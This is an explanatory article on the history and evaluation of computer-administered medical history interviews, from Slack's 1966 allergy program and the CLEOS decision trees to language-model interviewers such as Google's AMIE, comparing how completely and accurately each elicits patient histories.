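# Computer-administered patient interviews since 1966 and what they teach about AI that questions people

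## What a computer-administered patient interview is

In a computer-administered patient interview, a program asks a person questions directly and records the answers, with no human interviewer. The questions cover the patient's medical history, meaning present symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits. The patient may answer at a hospital terminal, on a tablet in a waiting room or at home a few days before an appointment, and the program usually summarizes the answers for the doctor. Physicians began to build these interviews in the mid-1960s, and for most of the time since then people wrote every question in advance. Since 2025 hospitals have also tested language models as interviewers. These are AI systems that are trained on text and write their own questions and replies, as chatbots do.

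### Why the history matters, and how doctors lose parts of it

Doctors usually take a patient's history by talking with them. In the textbook chapter *The Medical Interview*, Lichstein calls this conversation the physician's most versatile tool and one of the hardest clinical skills to master, because the doctor has to reason about the diagnosis and build rapport at the same time.

The best-known measurement of how much the history contributes to diagnosis is a British study, *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). Physicians in a weekly clinic noted the diagnosis in each new patient's referral letter, then wrote down their own after taking the history and again after the physical examination. Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis the clinic had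 finally accepted. The letter and history had been enough to reach that diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. The physical examination helped in seven others, and laboratory tests in the remaining seven.

Medical teachers have since turned this result into a saying, that a careful history gives the diagnosis 80 percent of the time. An estimate of 70 to 90 percent still circulates, for example in *Improving Clerkship to Enhance Patients' Quality of care (ICEPACQ)* (2024). The saying overstates the result, which Hampton and colleagues confined to patients whom a general practitioner had referred with non-urgent complaints. *A is for aphorism*, an article from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, also points out that 37 of the 80 patients ended with the diagnosis their own doctor had already given, so the lesson could equally be that "half the diagnosis is in the referral letter".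 Even so, the history contributed more to the diagnosis in that clinic than the examination and the tests together.

Doctors often have little time to take a patient's history. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019) covered 180 emergency encounters, and the median observation lasted 6.6 minutes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two hospitals in western China, where an ordinary consultation with a specialist averaged 4.41 minutes.

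More time would not prevent every omission, because a patient may not know what is worth mentioning. *Computers take histories better than doctors* (Smith, 2010) describes a demonstration at the Royal Society of Medicine in which a doctor from the audience questioned a professor playing a 65-year-old woman whose blood pressure had risen over the past ten days despite treatment. The doctor asked about stress, home, diet and new medicines, learned nothing useful, and told her to come back in two weeks. In the real case behind the demonstration, the woman had answered a computer's questions before she saw her doctor, including some about rare causes of raised blood pressure. She had been eating imported licorice. She did not realize this could matter, but her doctor saw it at once in the printed summary.

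One case chosen by an advocate does not show how often this happens. Smith also repeats a claim from a talk by John Bachman, a family physician at the Mayo Clinic, that doctors miss 54 percent of patients' problems and 45 percent of their concerns. Smith does not identify the studies behind these figures, and he discloses that he chaired a start-up in health information technology.

Recordings of real visits are firmer evidence. Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 primary care visits with 11 clinicians of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and compared the transcripts with the clinicians' notes. Most of the issues that patients brought up never reached the notes. Social or psychological topics appeared in the notes 92 percent of the time when the clinician raised them, but 45 percent of the time when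 the patient did. Nearly half of the notes also contained information that reviewers could not find in the transcript. Weiner and colleagues suspect templates, which insert standard text into a note whether or not anyone has checked it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which actors with concealed recorders visited 36 physicians. Across 105 visits, the notes left out 455 findings and contained 181 false ones.

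A fact can therefore be missing from the history because the doctor didn't ask about it, or heard the answer and didn't write it down. How much harm this causes is less certain. *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication* (2025) covers visits to American university clinics and the information doctors need to assess a common cold. Physicians failed to collect information on daily habits, such as smoking, in 19 percent of visits, but the study found no significant effect on the diagnosis. The result may be different for illnesses that are easier to misdiagnose than a cold.

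### From the paper form to the language model

The effort to save doctors' time began on paper. In 1947 Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell, and a few colleagues started work on the Cornell Medical Index, a form with 195 yes-no questions. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Computerizing Diagnosis* (2018) counts it among the most widely used health questionnaires of its time. Its purpose, according to Brodman and Erdmann's *The Cornell Medical Index* (1949), was to gather the important facts quickly and reliably before the doctor saw the patient. The questions were plain. A later version, the *Cornell Medical Index Questionnaire (CMI)*, asks whether the person needs glasses to read the newspaper and whether they often have to cough to clear their throat.

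Brodman's group intended the form as "an adjunct to, and not a substitute for, the oral interview", a description that Guthmann (1998) quotes with approval in *New-Patient Self-History Questionnaires in Primary Care*. Guthmann surveyed primary care offices in Chicago by telephone, and 53 percent of the 116 that responded gave new patients a paper history form. Six physicians complained that the form only duplicated work because they still had to ask all the questions themselves.

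Brodman's project later grew into the Medical Data Screen, an early computerized method for deriving diagnoses from answers that patients had already given. In 1966, the physician Warner Slack and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published the first program that questioned patients on a screen and used their replies to choose what came next. Slack (1998) recalls in *Cyber medicine* that the idea was controversial and that people kept asking whether the computer would replace the doctor.

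Other centers soon followed. Harvard Medical School's memorial notice, *Warner Vincent Slack*, names the Mayo Clinic, Massachusetts General Hospital, the University of Utah and Duke University. The reference list of *Patient-Computer Dialogue* (2018), a review of the field up to the late 1990s, shows how the range of subjects widened. Mayo physicians wrote about automating the general medical history in 1968. A psychiatric history program followed in 1971 and an interview to predict suicide risk in 1973. By 1983 researchers had also tried computer interviews about phobias, drinking and drug use, and the sexual histories of adolescent girls. People find many of these subjects hard to discuss with a doctor.

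Hospitals did not widely adopt the method. Zakim, Braun and colleagues (2008), in *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice*, find it paradoxical that interest declined just as computers became cheaper and software easier to write.

During the 1990s computer interviews spread to screening and survey research. In 1992 Slack's group reported on a computer interview that screened blood donors for HIV risk. Survey researchers adopted audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, or ACASI, in which a person hears the questions over headphones and answers on a device in private. On National Depression Screening Day in 1995 an automated telephone system gave 21,037 people a standard set of depression questions, and two years later it reached 116,374, according to *The Computer as Clinician Assistant* (1998).

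The web then let patients give a history from home before a visit. In 2007 Bachman described programs that patients used in the waiting room or at home and that sent their answers to the electronic health record. In Stuttgart, Zakim and colleagues let hospital patients choose between a workstation and a laptop in bed. About half of the patients had never used a computer, and a nurse showed them how to use the mouse. Later programs of this type run on tablets.

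The most recent systems to reach real clinics use language models. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Patients who used the chatbot on their own spent about three and a half minutes with it. Their consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who didn't use it.

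In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The practice belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the successor of the hospital that Slack joined in 1970.

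### Rules written in advance and questions written on the spot

A rule-based program contains every question it will ever ask. Its developers write the questions, the answers a patient can choose from, and the rules for which question follows each answer. Asking different questions depending on the answers is called branching. The Stuttgart program had 8,018 nodes, points where it asked a question or moved to another topic. A patient whose chest pain always comes with swallowing goes from questions about the heart to questions about swallowing disorders. Patients who give the same answers get the same questions, and a doctor who wonders why the program asked something can look up the rule.

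Such a program can ask only the questions its authors thought of, and it cannot understand sentences. In Stuttgart this caused trouble at the first step, where patients had to pick their main complaint from menus. Several who had told a doctor about chest pain chose heart problems or breathing problems because they reached those entries before the one for chest pain.

A language model has learned from a large amount of text how sentences and conversations continue, and it composes each question from what the patient has typed so far instead of working from such a list. AMIE bases its questions on a running summary of the patient, a note of the information still missing, and a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. Its developers give it written instructions that set out five phases, from the greeting and the main complaint to the close,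 but don't specify the wording of the questions.

Patients can therefore answer in their own words, correct the summary and ask questions back. AMIE also ended by telling them which diagnoses they might discuss with their doctor. But nobody can read through all the questions beforehand, two patients with the same illness may have quite different conversations, and the model may state something false. Brodeur and colleagues had a physician watch every chat over a video call, ready to interrupt, and told these supervisors to correct any errors or invented statements with the patient afterward.

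A team that tests a rule-based program can publish the program's questions, and another team can ask other patients exactly the same ones. A trial of a language model covers only a sample of its possible conversations, and the next version of the model may produce different ones.

### How researchers judge the interviews

Most of the evidence rests on three kinds of comparison, and each of them answers a different question.

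Researchers comparing a computer with a clinician usually have the same patients complete both interviews, then count what each record contains that the other lacks. This is meant to measure completeness, the share of relevant facts that a history contains. Zakim and colleagues did this with 45 hospital patients and found many problems in the computer's histories that were missing from the doctors'. But they took the doctors' histories from the hospital charts, so a problem that a patient described and the doctor never wrote down would count as one the doctor had missed. The Veterans Affairs recordings suggest that such omissions are common. The gap still matters for care, because the next doctor reads the chart, but it is weaker evidence that the computer is better at elicitation, which means drawing out information by asking questions. A longer list may also contain more false positives,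 which are recorded problems that the patient does not have.

Comparing a computer interview with a paper form separates the effect of the machine from the effect of the questionnaire. A printed form doesn't skip questions or run short of time either, so if a program finds more than a doctor does, the reason may be the fixed list of questions, and a cheap form would have done as well. Skinner and Allen, whose 1983 study is cited in *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, compared a computer with both a face-to-face interview and a self-report form on alcohol, drugs and tobacco. Such designs are more informative than comparing a computer only with a doctor.

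Neither comparison can show that an answer is true. Researchers need a reference standard for that, meaning independent evidence such as a laboratory test or a later diagnosis. One of the Stuttgart patients, a 76-year-old woman, had angina according to her doctor but no acute disease according to the computer's history. A catheter examination of her heart was negative. In two other patients, the computer's history failed to report angina.

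A later diagnosis is the easier standard to obtain, but it may not be fully independent. Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. The doctors who saw the patients had received AMIE's transcript beforehand, including its list of possible diagnoses, so the AI may have influenced the standard used to judge it.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluations of chatbots have mostly measured diagnostic accuracy or user satisfaction, with less attention to how complete the collected history is. The older literature measured completeness most often, so it is tempting to fill the gap with its results.

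Whether that is legitimate depends on what produced those results. Most come from programs with fixed questions, which a hospital or university group ran in a clinic for a doctor who could read the answers. Google researchers helped run the Boston study, and the chatbot in the Chinese trial relied on a commercial model, but in both a doctor saw every patient soon afterward. Someone who describes the same symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot at home may have no doctor waiting and may not know who keeps the conversation. Some of the old findings probably depend only on a machine covering a long list of topics without rushing the patient, while others may depend on the exact wording of the questions or the confidentiality of a clinic. It is therefore unclear which of them hold for an AI that words its own questions and may belong to a company.

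## How the program decides what to ask next

After every answer, an interviewer has to decide what to ask next and whether to go on. Developers have handled these decisions in different ways since 1966.

### The allergy interview of 1966

Slack wrote the first interview for the LINC (Laboratory Instrument Computer), a small machine that Wesley Clark and Charles Molnar developed at MIT in 1962. Neurophysiologists used it mainly to study animals. Its screen flickered more when it showed more characters, so Slack had to keep his questions short, which he thought improved his writing.

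*A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) describes a computer interview about allergy symptoms. Each question appeared on a screen, and the patient answered by pressing one of four keys. The program stored the answer on magnetic tape and used it to choose the next question, so it could skip the details of a symptom the patient did not have. At the end it printed the significant answers as short phrases for immediate use.

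The first patient was an older man who was about to go home after a heart attack. As he read questions such as "Have you ever had hives?", he talked back to the screen and laughed at some of the computer's comments, including a few that Slack had not meant to be funny. None of this could affect the interview, because the program registered only the keys he pressed.

Slack's group then compared the computer's allergy histories of 50 patients with what doctors had recorded. The computer did better on past history, but its account of present asthma was less detailed. This is roughly what one would expect, because a past history consists largely of things that somebody has to remember to ask about, and a program reliably works through its list. The story of a current illness depends more on following up what the patient has just said, and answers limited to four keys leave little to follow up.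 The study had no reference standard, so Harvard Medical School's memorial notice goes too far in describing it as a sign that the computer might be more accurate than a physician.

Slack later tried to use more than key presses in the interview. *Computer-based interviewing system dealing with nonverbal behavior as well as keyboard responses* (Slack, 1971) describes a program that measured the patient's heart rate and the time taken to answer each question, and could use either to choose the next question. Doctors use posture and facial expression to judge how a patient feels and how far to rely on the answers, but their own expressions also influence the patient, which makes the effect of nonverbal behavior hard to study. A computer avoids that problem, but its measurements are not easy to interpret. Slack's review *Patient-Computer Dialogue* reports that older people take longer to respond,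 so a rule that treated every slow answer as a sign of unease would often be wrong about them.

A 1972 paper, also called *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, describes a program that Slack wrote with his brother Charles to let patients speak. The program used the patient's key presses to choose the text on the screen, which encouraged the patient to talk about the problem into a tape recorder. The computer could detect speech but not understand it. Eight participants believed being alone helped them put their thoughts into words, and four thought talking to the computer might have helped them. For *Talking to a computer about emotional problems* (1977), Slack and Slack gave 32 people one such interview with a computer and another with a doctor.

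Patients could now say whatever they liked, but what they said did not affect the next question. People still wanted to say more. Over nine years, more than 3,200 employees of Slack's Boston hospital took a computer interview about their health, and about half said they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than it asked.

### Trees, gates and rules

The program that Zakim and colleagues tested in Stuttgart used extensive branching. Later versions are called CLEOS, for Clinical Expert Operating System. Its developers divided medical knowledge into decision trees, each covering one issue such as heart failure or high blood pressure. Each answer leads to another question, a different tree or an end point. Patients answer most questions with yes or no or by choosing from a list, and some by marking a drawing, for example to show which joints hurt.

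Each tree has a gate, a test of earlier answers that the program runs before opening the tree. The gate for the first tree on chest pain checks the answers to two earlier questions. A patient who answered yes to either enters the tree, and everyone else goes on to the next tree in the sequence. Gates make the program usable, since nobody could go through all 8,018 nodes.

When a man with chest pain passes this gate, the program asks how bad the pain is, what it feels like, where it is, whether it spreads, what brings it on and what other symptoms come with it. These questions are based on the pattern of coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the vessels that supply the heart. If his answers describe pleuritic pain, which is sharp and worsens with breathing, the program switches to its lung trees. If they suggest a swallowing disorder, it switches to questions about swallowing and then continues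 with the rest of the digestive system.

He still gets the questions about his heart because a master tree, above all the others, takes every patient through every organ system, whatever the first complaint was. It also covers past medical events, medicines, allergies and social circumstances, and the interview ends with family history. The gates still apply, so he answers a few questions about his kidneys, for example, and gets more only if his answers trigger them.

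After the patient gives the last answer, a separate set of rules combines the answers with AND, OR and NOT to produce a report. Some problems, such as high blood pressure, need only one answer, but an entry such as "Symptoms compatible with angina" depends on a combination. For example, in *Performance of computerized self-reported medical history taking and HEAR score*, Brandberg, Schierenbeck and colleagues (2024) checked CLEOS answers for three features: pain in the center of the chest, pain brought on by exertion or emotion, and pain relieved by rest or nitrate medicine. They rated a history highly suspicious if it had all three, moderately suspicious if it had two, and slightly suspicious if it had one or none.

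By then the program had grown to more than 17,000 decision nodes and ran on tablets in a Stockholm emergency department. The developers had moved the questions about chest pain and heart risk to the front because some patients would not have time to finish. The master tree guarantees full coverage only for patients who reach the end, and even with the new order, 312 of 1,000 stopped before giving all the answers the risk score needed.

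### Questions built from a list of gaps

AMIE does not follow a fixed tree of questions. Brodeur and colleagues built the clinic version on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, without further training on medical material. The system keeps a summary, a differential diagnosis, a list of missing information and a draft treatment plan, and revises them all as the conversation goes on.

Each of the five phases has its own instructions:

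- **Intake.** AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
- **History taking.** It asks about symptoms and background, and it takes its questions from the gaps in its notes and the diagnoses it is considering. If a blood clot and pneumonia were both on the list, for instance, it would have reason to ask about a swollen leg and about fever.
- **Diagnostic validation.** It asks whatever would help to separate the remaining diagnoses, then summarizes the case and invites the patient to correct it.
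- **Delivery of the assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses and next steps, with disclaimers, as matters to raise with the doctor.
- **Wrap-up.** It answers questions until the patient chooses to stop, and sometimes revises its assessment.

The phases have changed from version to version. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier AMIE that had three phases and could also ask the patient for material other than text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) gives the stopping rule for another version, which shares its diagnosis only with a supervising doctor. Before each reply, this version updates its summary and then either asks another question or ends the phase. It ends the first phase when it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, and the second when it is highly confident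 in a refined diagnosis. A limit on the number of turns can end either phase sooner.

The model itself estimates what is "enough", and AMIE has nothing like a master tree to override that estimate. In the Boston study, physicians who reviewed the conversations found the family history inadequate in four of 98 cases, the past medical history in two and the medicines in one. In 43 cases they judged it acceptable that AMIE had left out family history, which is probably sensible in an urgent appointment about a single complaint. CLEOS covers family history last and would have asked every patient who got that far.

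Free conversation has an advantage at the start of the interview, because patients are more likely to reveal their real concerns than when they have to pick a complaint from a menu. Two patients in the Boston study wanted to discuss something other than the complaint recorded in their charts. One concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study excluded both subjects, so the two patients had to leave it.

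### A graph that the model can extend

Developers can also give a language model a fixed set of questions and let it add to them. Reis, Henriques and colleagues (2025), in *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews*, did this for emergency departments. They took 1,020 diagnostic algorithms (step-by-step guides for doctors) from the journal *American Family Physician* and used a language model to turn the steps into questions for patients. They then grouped similar questions and kept the most general ones, which gave them 11 opening questions under ten headings, including medicines, allergies and family history.

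These questions are the starting points of a graph. Each question has a priority, which the team set by hand for the opening questions. It also has a state, which is "open" if the patient has not yet seen it, "explore" if it may need follow-up, and "closed" once the answer is sufficient. After each reply, the language model can either prune, which closes the question and moves the interview to the next open one, or expand, which adds follow-up questions to the graph. A patient who mentions discomfort without details would then be asked how long it has lasted, how strong it is and where it is. The system finishes one line of questions before starting another, so that the patient does not have to jump between questions about the heart and the lungs.

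To decide when to stop, the system calculates the share of headings that the patient has answered:

termination score = headings answered / all headings

The interview usually continues until the share of headings covered reaches 0.99, which means all ten if there are ten. For routine cases the designers suggest 0.80, or eight of the ten. A cap on the number of exchanges can end the interview earlier.

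This guarantees less than the master tree does. The opening question for the review of organ systems is only about recent weight loss, and a clear answer to it could count as covering the whole heading. The model is also instructed to collect as much information as possible without asking too many questions, and it must decide for itself how to balance the two. Reis and colleagues did not test with patients whether it finds that balance. Five Portuguese physicians tried the software and rated its usability and the effort it took.

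One clear benefit of the fixed part of the graph is that anyone can criticize it in advance. For example, one of the opening questions is "Do you consume alcohol or use recreational drugs?" A reader can see at once that a doctor couldn't tell from a "yes" which the patient meant.

### How the interviews go wrong

When a rule-based program fails, its developers can trace the cause. CLEOS keeps a searchable record of each question, each answer and their order, which Zakim and colleagues used to investigate cases in which the computer had missed something. A 24-year-old woman with a kidney infection had chosen kidney problems as her complaint, but an error in the program's logic kept it from asking the suitable questions it contained. The computer did not report weight loss in two patients and night sweats in two, because it asked about these symptoms only in connection with particular diseases.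 It could not find skin lesions because it had no questions about them.

Other failures came from patients' answers. One man entered that he was in the hospital for heart disease and a catheter examination, then denied chest pain, angina, a past heart attack and shortness of breath. The computer's history listed no acute disease, although an angiogram, an X-ray image of the vessels, showed coronary disease. A doctor would probably have asked him why he needed the catheter. Zakim and colleagues propose adding feedback loops to catch mistaken answers.

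The problem with the menus of main complaints was less serious than it looks. When a patient with chest pain had picked another entry, the details of the illness still agreed well with the doctor's account in most cases, because the trees led to similar questions from either starting point. Once the program's authors correct a faulty gate, the correction applies to every later patient.

Fixed wording also lets a program test whether answers are reliable by repeating selected questions, as Slack's program for women with urinary infections did. Rule-based wording can also vary. Converse, the language his laboratory developed for writing interviews, could adapt the text on the screen to what the patient had already entered.

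It is harder to find out why a language model left something out. AMIE writes out its reasoning and a provisional list of diagnoses between turns, and the Boston team used these notes to follow how the list changed during each conversation. The notes help, but they contain no rule that someone could correct. The underlying model also changed halfway through the study. After 50 of the 100 conversations, AMIE had become slow, so the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality.

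In exchange, patients get a conversation. Boston patients interviewed afterward preferred a specific account of their complaint to the usual checklist, and many called AMIE empathetic. The supervising physicians noted that it asked appropriate follow-up questions and could steer a rambling story back to the important details.

Other models have done worse at this. *Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models diagnosed less accurately when they had to question a patient than when they received the whole case in writing. Models often failed to ask focused follow-up questions. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turn hospital notes into imaginary conversations between doctor and patient. The doctor in them sometimes missed key findings or presumed a symptom the patient had not yet mentioned.

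An interviewer that mentions findings a real patient has not reported is asking leading questions. For example, "How long have you had the fever?" invites a patient without a fever to say they have one. The evidence for this danger is indirect, however, because GPT-4o could reveal findings from the notes it was given, whereas a chatbot meeting a new patient does not know them.

Zhou and colleagues used a second pass by a language model to correct such errors, then trained a smaller model on the improved conversations. A decision tree linking findings to possible diagnoses had guided the writing, so the tree shaped the model's habits without controlling its questions. In a further stage of training, they scored each practice interview with a simulated patient by this formula:

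R = Recall + (Recall / Recall_max) × (1 − rank / 5) − αT / 2

Recall is the share of the findings in the patient's note that the interview brought out, and Recall_max is the highest recall among the practice interviews. Rank is the position of the correct diagnosis among the model's five suggestions, and an interview scores zero if the correct diagnosis is not among them. T is the number of turns, and α sets the penalty for length. Because the diagnosis term depends on recall, a lucky guess after a poor interview scores low. The trained model ranked the correct diagnosis first 21 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did, but only on simulated patients with one of ten conditions.

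Training on this formula can also narrow an interview. The findings come only from the part of the note that describes the present illness, so a question about anything the hospital doctor left out of that part adds nothing to recall, and the extra turn lowers the score. Training would therefore tend to discourage the broad questions that CLEOS asks everyone from its master tree, including questions about things that doctors forget to ask or write down.

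## How complete and how accurate the answers are

Broad questions make a history longer, but the additional entries may be trivial or wrong. Most researchers have counted entries, which does not directly measure completeness or accuracy.

### What the early studies counted

*Toward Automating the Medical History* (Mayne, Weksel and Scholtz, 1968) describes one of the first programs to cover the general history. Patients at the Mayo Clinic answered questions at a terminal, and the program turned the answers into a short summary in medical language. Mayne's group compared the summaries with the clinic's usual records. According to *Some Experience with an Automated Medical History Questionnaire* (Rockart, McLean and colleagues, 1971), they judged that the program had collected information on past illnesses and surgery significantly better than the physicians had. Slack's allergy interview had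 also done best on past history.

Rockart and colleagues also describe a review of 56 cases by Jerome Grossman's group at Massachusetts General Hospital, which had presented its program at a conference in 1968. The computer recorded more findings than the physicians did. It also averaged two false positives and three false negatives per history, where a false negative is a problem that the patient has but the history records as absent. Rockart and colleagues define false positives as findings that the computer recorded and the physician did not. That can't be literally right, because two extra findings and three missed ones would leave the computer with fewer findings than the physician. Grossman probably counted only the findings that a physician's record contradicted.

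Rockart's team compared computer summaries with doctors' notes, item by item, for 40 patients at the Lahey Clinic in Boston. The clinic mailed new patients a paper form with 392 yes-no questions, and a computer converted the answers into a summary for the doctor. On average, the summary had 46 items, of which the doctor had noted 21, contradicted one and not mentioned 24. The doctor had also recorded two findings that were not in the summary.

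Few of the doctors' omissions look like failures to take a proper history. More than 60 percent were details about a symptom, a habit or a relative's illness. For example, 24 patients stated how many years they had smoked, but only one doctor wrote it down. Nine patients described their stomach pain as crampy, and no doctor recorded this. The doctors also had the summary at hand during the visit, so they may have seen little point in copying from it.

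The clinic later made the summary the only history in the chart, so doctors had to correct it by hand. Some of the more careful doctors then marked three to four times as many false positives as the team had counted before. Rockart and colleagues concluded that the earlier count had been too low. This is plausible because a doctor who ignores a wrong entry leaves no record of the error.

Lucas, Card and colleagues built a program that adapted to each patient and used a specially designed keyboard. In *Computer interrogation of patients* (*British Medical Journal*, 1976), they evaluated how accurately it elicited symptoms, as well as its cost and its acceptability to patients.

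By 2003 Bachman could review 61 clinical tests of computer interviews. Twenty-eight of them compared the computer's histories with physicians' histories, and the computer did better in 25. This count does not show how many facts the doctors missed or how important those facts were. Zakim and colleagues point out that some of these studies compared numbers of symptoms and others compared numbers of questions asked. None described the problems that the computer or the doctor had found. A program that asked more questions than a doctor would do better in some of these comparisons even if the extra questions brought out nothing useful. Only six of the 61 programs covered general medicine.

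*Improving Care With an Automated Patient History* (Bachman, 2007) reports that computer interviews produced 2.9 times as much data as physicians documented in infertility and 1.6 times as much in general gynecology. It also cites two studies that found 35 and 56 percent more information. The evaluation of an interview about life events is more informative because the evaluators considered whether the information mattered. They found 40 percent more important new information, and communication improved with 22 percent of the patients.

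In at least one trial, researchers randomly assigned outpatients to usual care or to a computer interview combined with advice for the doctor, and found no difference in the number of problems detected. Zakim and colleagues object that the patients were fairly young and that the published report doesn't show how ill they were. The objection has some merit, because healthy patients have fewer problems to detect.

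### Comparisons with the hospital chart

In Stuttgart, Zakim and colleagues improved on the older comparisons by listing the problems themselves. A nurse chose patients on the internal medicine, cardiology and kidney wards who had been admitted as emergencies. Nobody refused, and 98 patients took the computer interview after a doctor had taken their history. The comparison covers the 45 who took it within 48 hours of seeing the doctor, because later interviews no longer gave an adequate account of the illness that had brought the patient in.

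The computer's histories contained 160 problems missing from the charts, about 3.5 per patient, while the charts contained 13 missing from the computer's histories. The 160 included 12 cases of irregular heartbeat, 10 patients with symptoms of heart failure that nobody had diagnosed, 10 at high risk of falling, and 7 elderly men with symptoms of urinary obstruction. The computer also recorded four penicillin allergies, compared with two in the charts, but missed one patient's codeine allergy.

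The total depends on what counts as one problem. Diabetes accounts for 23 of the 160 problems: 13 patients had symptoms of low blood sugar, five did not check their blood sugar adequately, and five did not know their treatment plan. The same patient could appear in all three groups. Gout that had caused no symptoms for a year counted the same as untreated major depression.

Zakim designed the program and held a US patent on its technology, though he had assigned the patent to a foundation and had no right to royalties. He listed the problems in the computer's histories and tabulated the comparison, while two colleagues read the charts. He knew which histories came from his program when he decided what to list. The order of the interviews may also have favored the computer, because talking to the doctor first could have reminded patients of things they then told the program. Zakim and colleagues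 acknowledge this, but say that medical ethics and liability law prevented them from having the computer interview acutely ill patients first.

Nobody went back to the patients to check the 160 problems. Zakim and colleagues argue that false positives cannot explain the result, because the program interprets whole series of answers instead of listing symptoms. That would reduce trivial entries, but a rule that combines wrong answers still produces a wrong entry. They also propose that an independent observer question the patients again. Without that step, the 160 problems are only differences between two records, and we don't know how many of them the doctors really missed. Three patients with diabetes made the opposite mistake, answering "no" when the program asked them directly whether they had it.

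A later study in a Stockholm emergency department mostly avoided the problem of order, because almost all of its 410 patients with chest pain took the CLEOS interview before a doctor examined them. The doctors did not see the results. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* (Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues, 2021) compares the computer's data with the electronic health records, but only for facts that a patient has to supply.

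In 213 of the 410 records, the doctor had entered no usable location for the pain, and 224 had no entry on whether it spread. The computer had a location for every patient and lacked an answer on spreading for eight, six of them because of a programming error. The researchers also looked for four basic facts: where the pain was, whether it spread to the jaw or neck, whether it began during physical activity, and whether the patient had taken nitroglycerin for it. Doctors had recorded all four for three patients, and the computer for 409.

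This is strong evidence that emergency records are incomplete, but not that the doctors failed to ask. The conflicts between the two sources are harder to interpret.

| Finding | Patients, doctor's record | Patients, computer interview | Patients with the finding in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in the center of the chest | 94 | 256 | 77 |
| Pain spreading to the jaw or neck | 30 | 48 | 6 |
| Pain that began during physical activity | 68 | 44 | 14 |
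| Sweating | 23 | 106 | 14 |

Doctors had recorded that the pain spread to the jaw or neck in 30 patients, and 24 of them denied it to the computer. Zakim and colleagues treated the computer as the standard, using its figures as the expected values in their statistics and expressing agreement as a share of its findings. But nobody asked the patients which version was right, so the conflicts show only that at least one source was often wrong.

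Either the doctor's record or the patient's answers could be wrong. If pain began while a patient was carrying groceries upstairs, the doctor may record physical activity, but the patient may not think of groceries when a screen asks about exercise. A doctor who suspects a heart attack may also write down the textbook symptoms. Zakim and colleagues could rule out forgetting as the reason the two sources disagreed about where a past pain was, because the disagreement was just as common when the patient was still in pain. They also excluded two people who seemed to have entered false answers on purpose, for instance by selecting every possible site of pain.

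The most recent comparison is a randomized trial, but its main result is close to circular. In *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*, Roemer, Wilhelmi and colleagues (2026) assigned 43 patients at risk of an inflammatory rheumatic disease, such as psoriatic arthritis, to usual care or to an online questionnaire before their appointment. Idana, a commercial German product, turned the answers into text that the doctor could paste into the note. A reviewer unaware of the patients' groups checked how many items from a fixed list appeared in each note. The median note contained 100 percent of the items with the questionnaire and 46.9 percent without it.

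The list contained the same items as the questionnaire, and the doctors copied the text almost word for word into all 22 notes, so a score of 100 percent was almost guaranteed. Roemer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that 46.9 percent doesn't mean doctors failed to ask about the rest. The reviewer checked only whether an item was present, so a wrong answer raised the score as much as a right one.

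The trial does show that doctors will use such a text when it takes no effort, which solves the problem of doctors hearing answers and never writing them down. In the usual-care group, scores ranged from 75 percent for rheumatologists' patients to 10 percent for patients in the orthopedic clinic, where doctors seldom documented the signs that back pain is inflammatory. One of the five orthopedic patients who used the questionnaire reported all of these signs, and the clinic referred that patient to a rheumatologist.

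### What a checklist does for doctors

A fixed list of questions may explain part of the computer's advantage. Zakim and colleagues call the improvement from such a list alone the checklist effect, and they concede that the studies in Bachman's review cannot separate it from the effect of the computer. Their own Stuttgart study cannot either, because the doctors there worked without a list.

*Validity and Reliability of a Self-Administered Health History Questionnaire* describes a 1979 study by Pecoraro, Inui and colleagues at the Seattle Veterans Administration hospital. Twenty-three patients filled in a paper form of about 115 questions without help. Two others could not complete it because of brain disorders. Two days later, each patient answered the same questions in a different order and then saw a doctor who had not read the form. The doctor took a full history, with ample time and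 a checklist of the same topics. Afterward, the doctor compared the form with the interview and discussed every discrepancy with the patient on the spot.

Of the form's 2,647 answers, 47 (1.8 percent) were false positives and 74 (2.8 percent) were false negatives. Another 31 were correct positives that the doctor had missed despite the checklist. Per patient, the form missed about three things that the doctor found, and the doctor missed just over one that the form found. The Stuttgart result was the reverse, with doctors missing 160 problems and the computer 13.

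The checklist may not explain the whole reversal, because the two studies differ in other ways. The Seattle form had few follow-up questions, and the study had only 23 patients, mostly older men. But Pecoraro and colleagues avoided the two weaknesses of the Stuttgart comparison by not relying on what doctors wrote in a chart and by asking patients to settle the disagreements. Under these conditions, most of the form's advantage disappeared. Much of what computer interviews seem to add is probably the list itself and the time to go through it.

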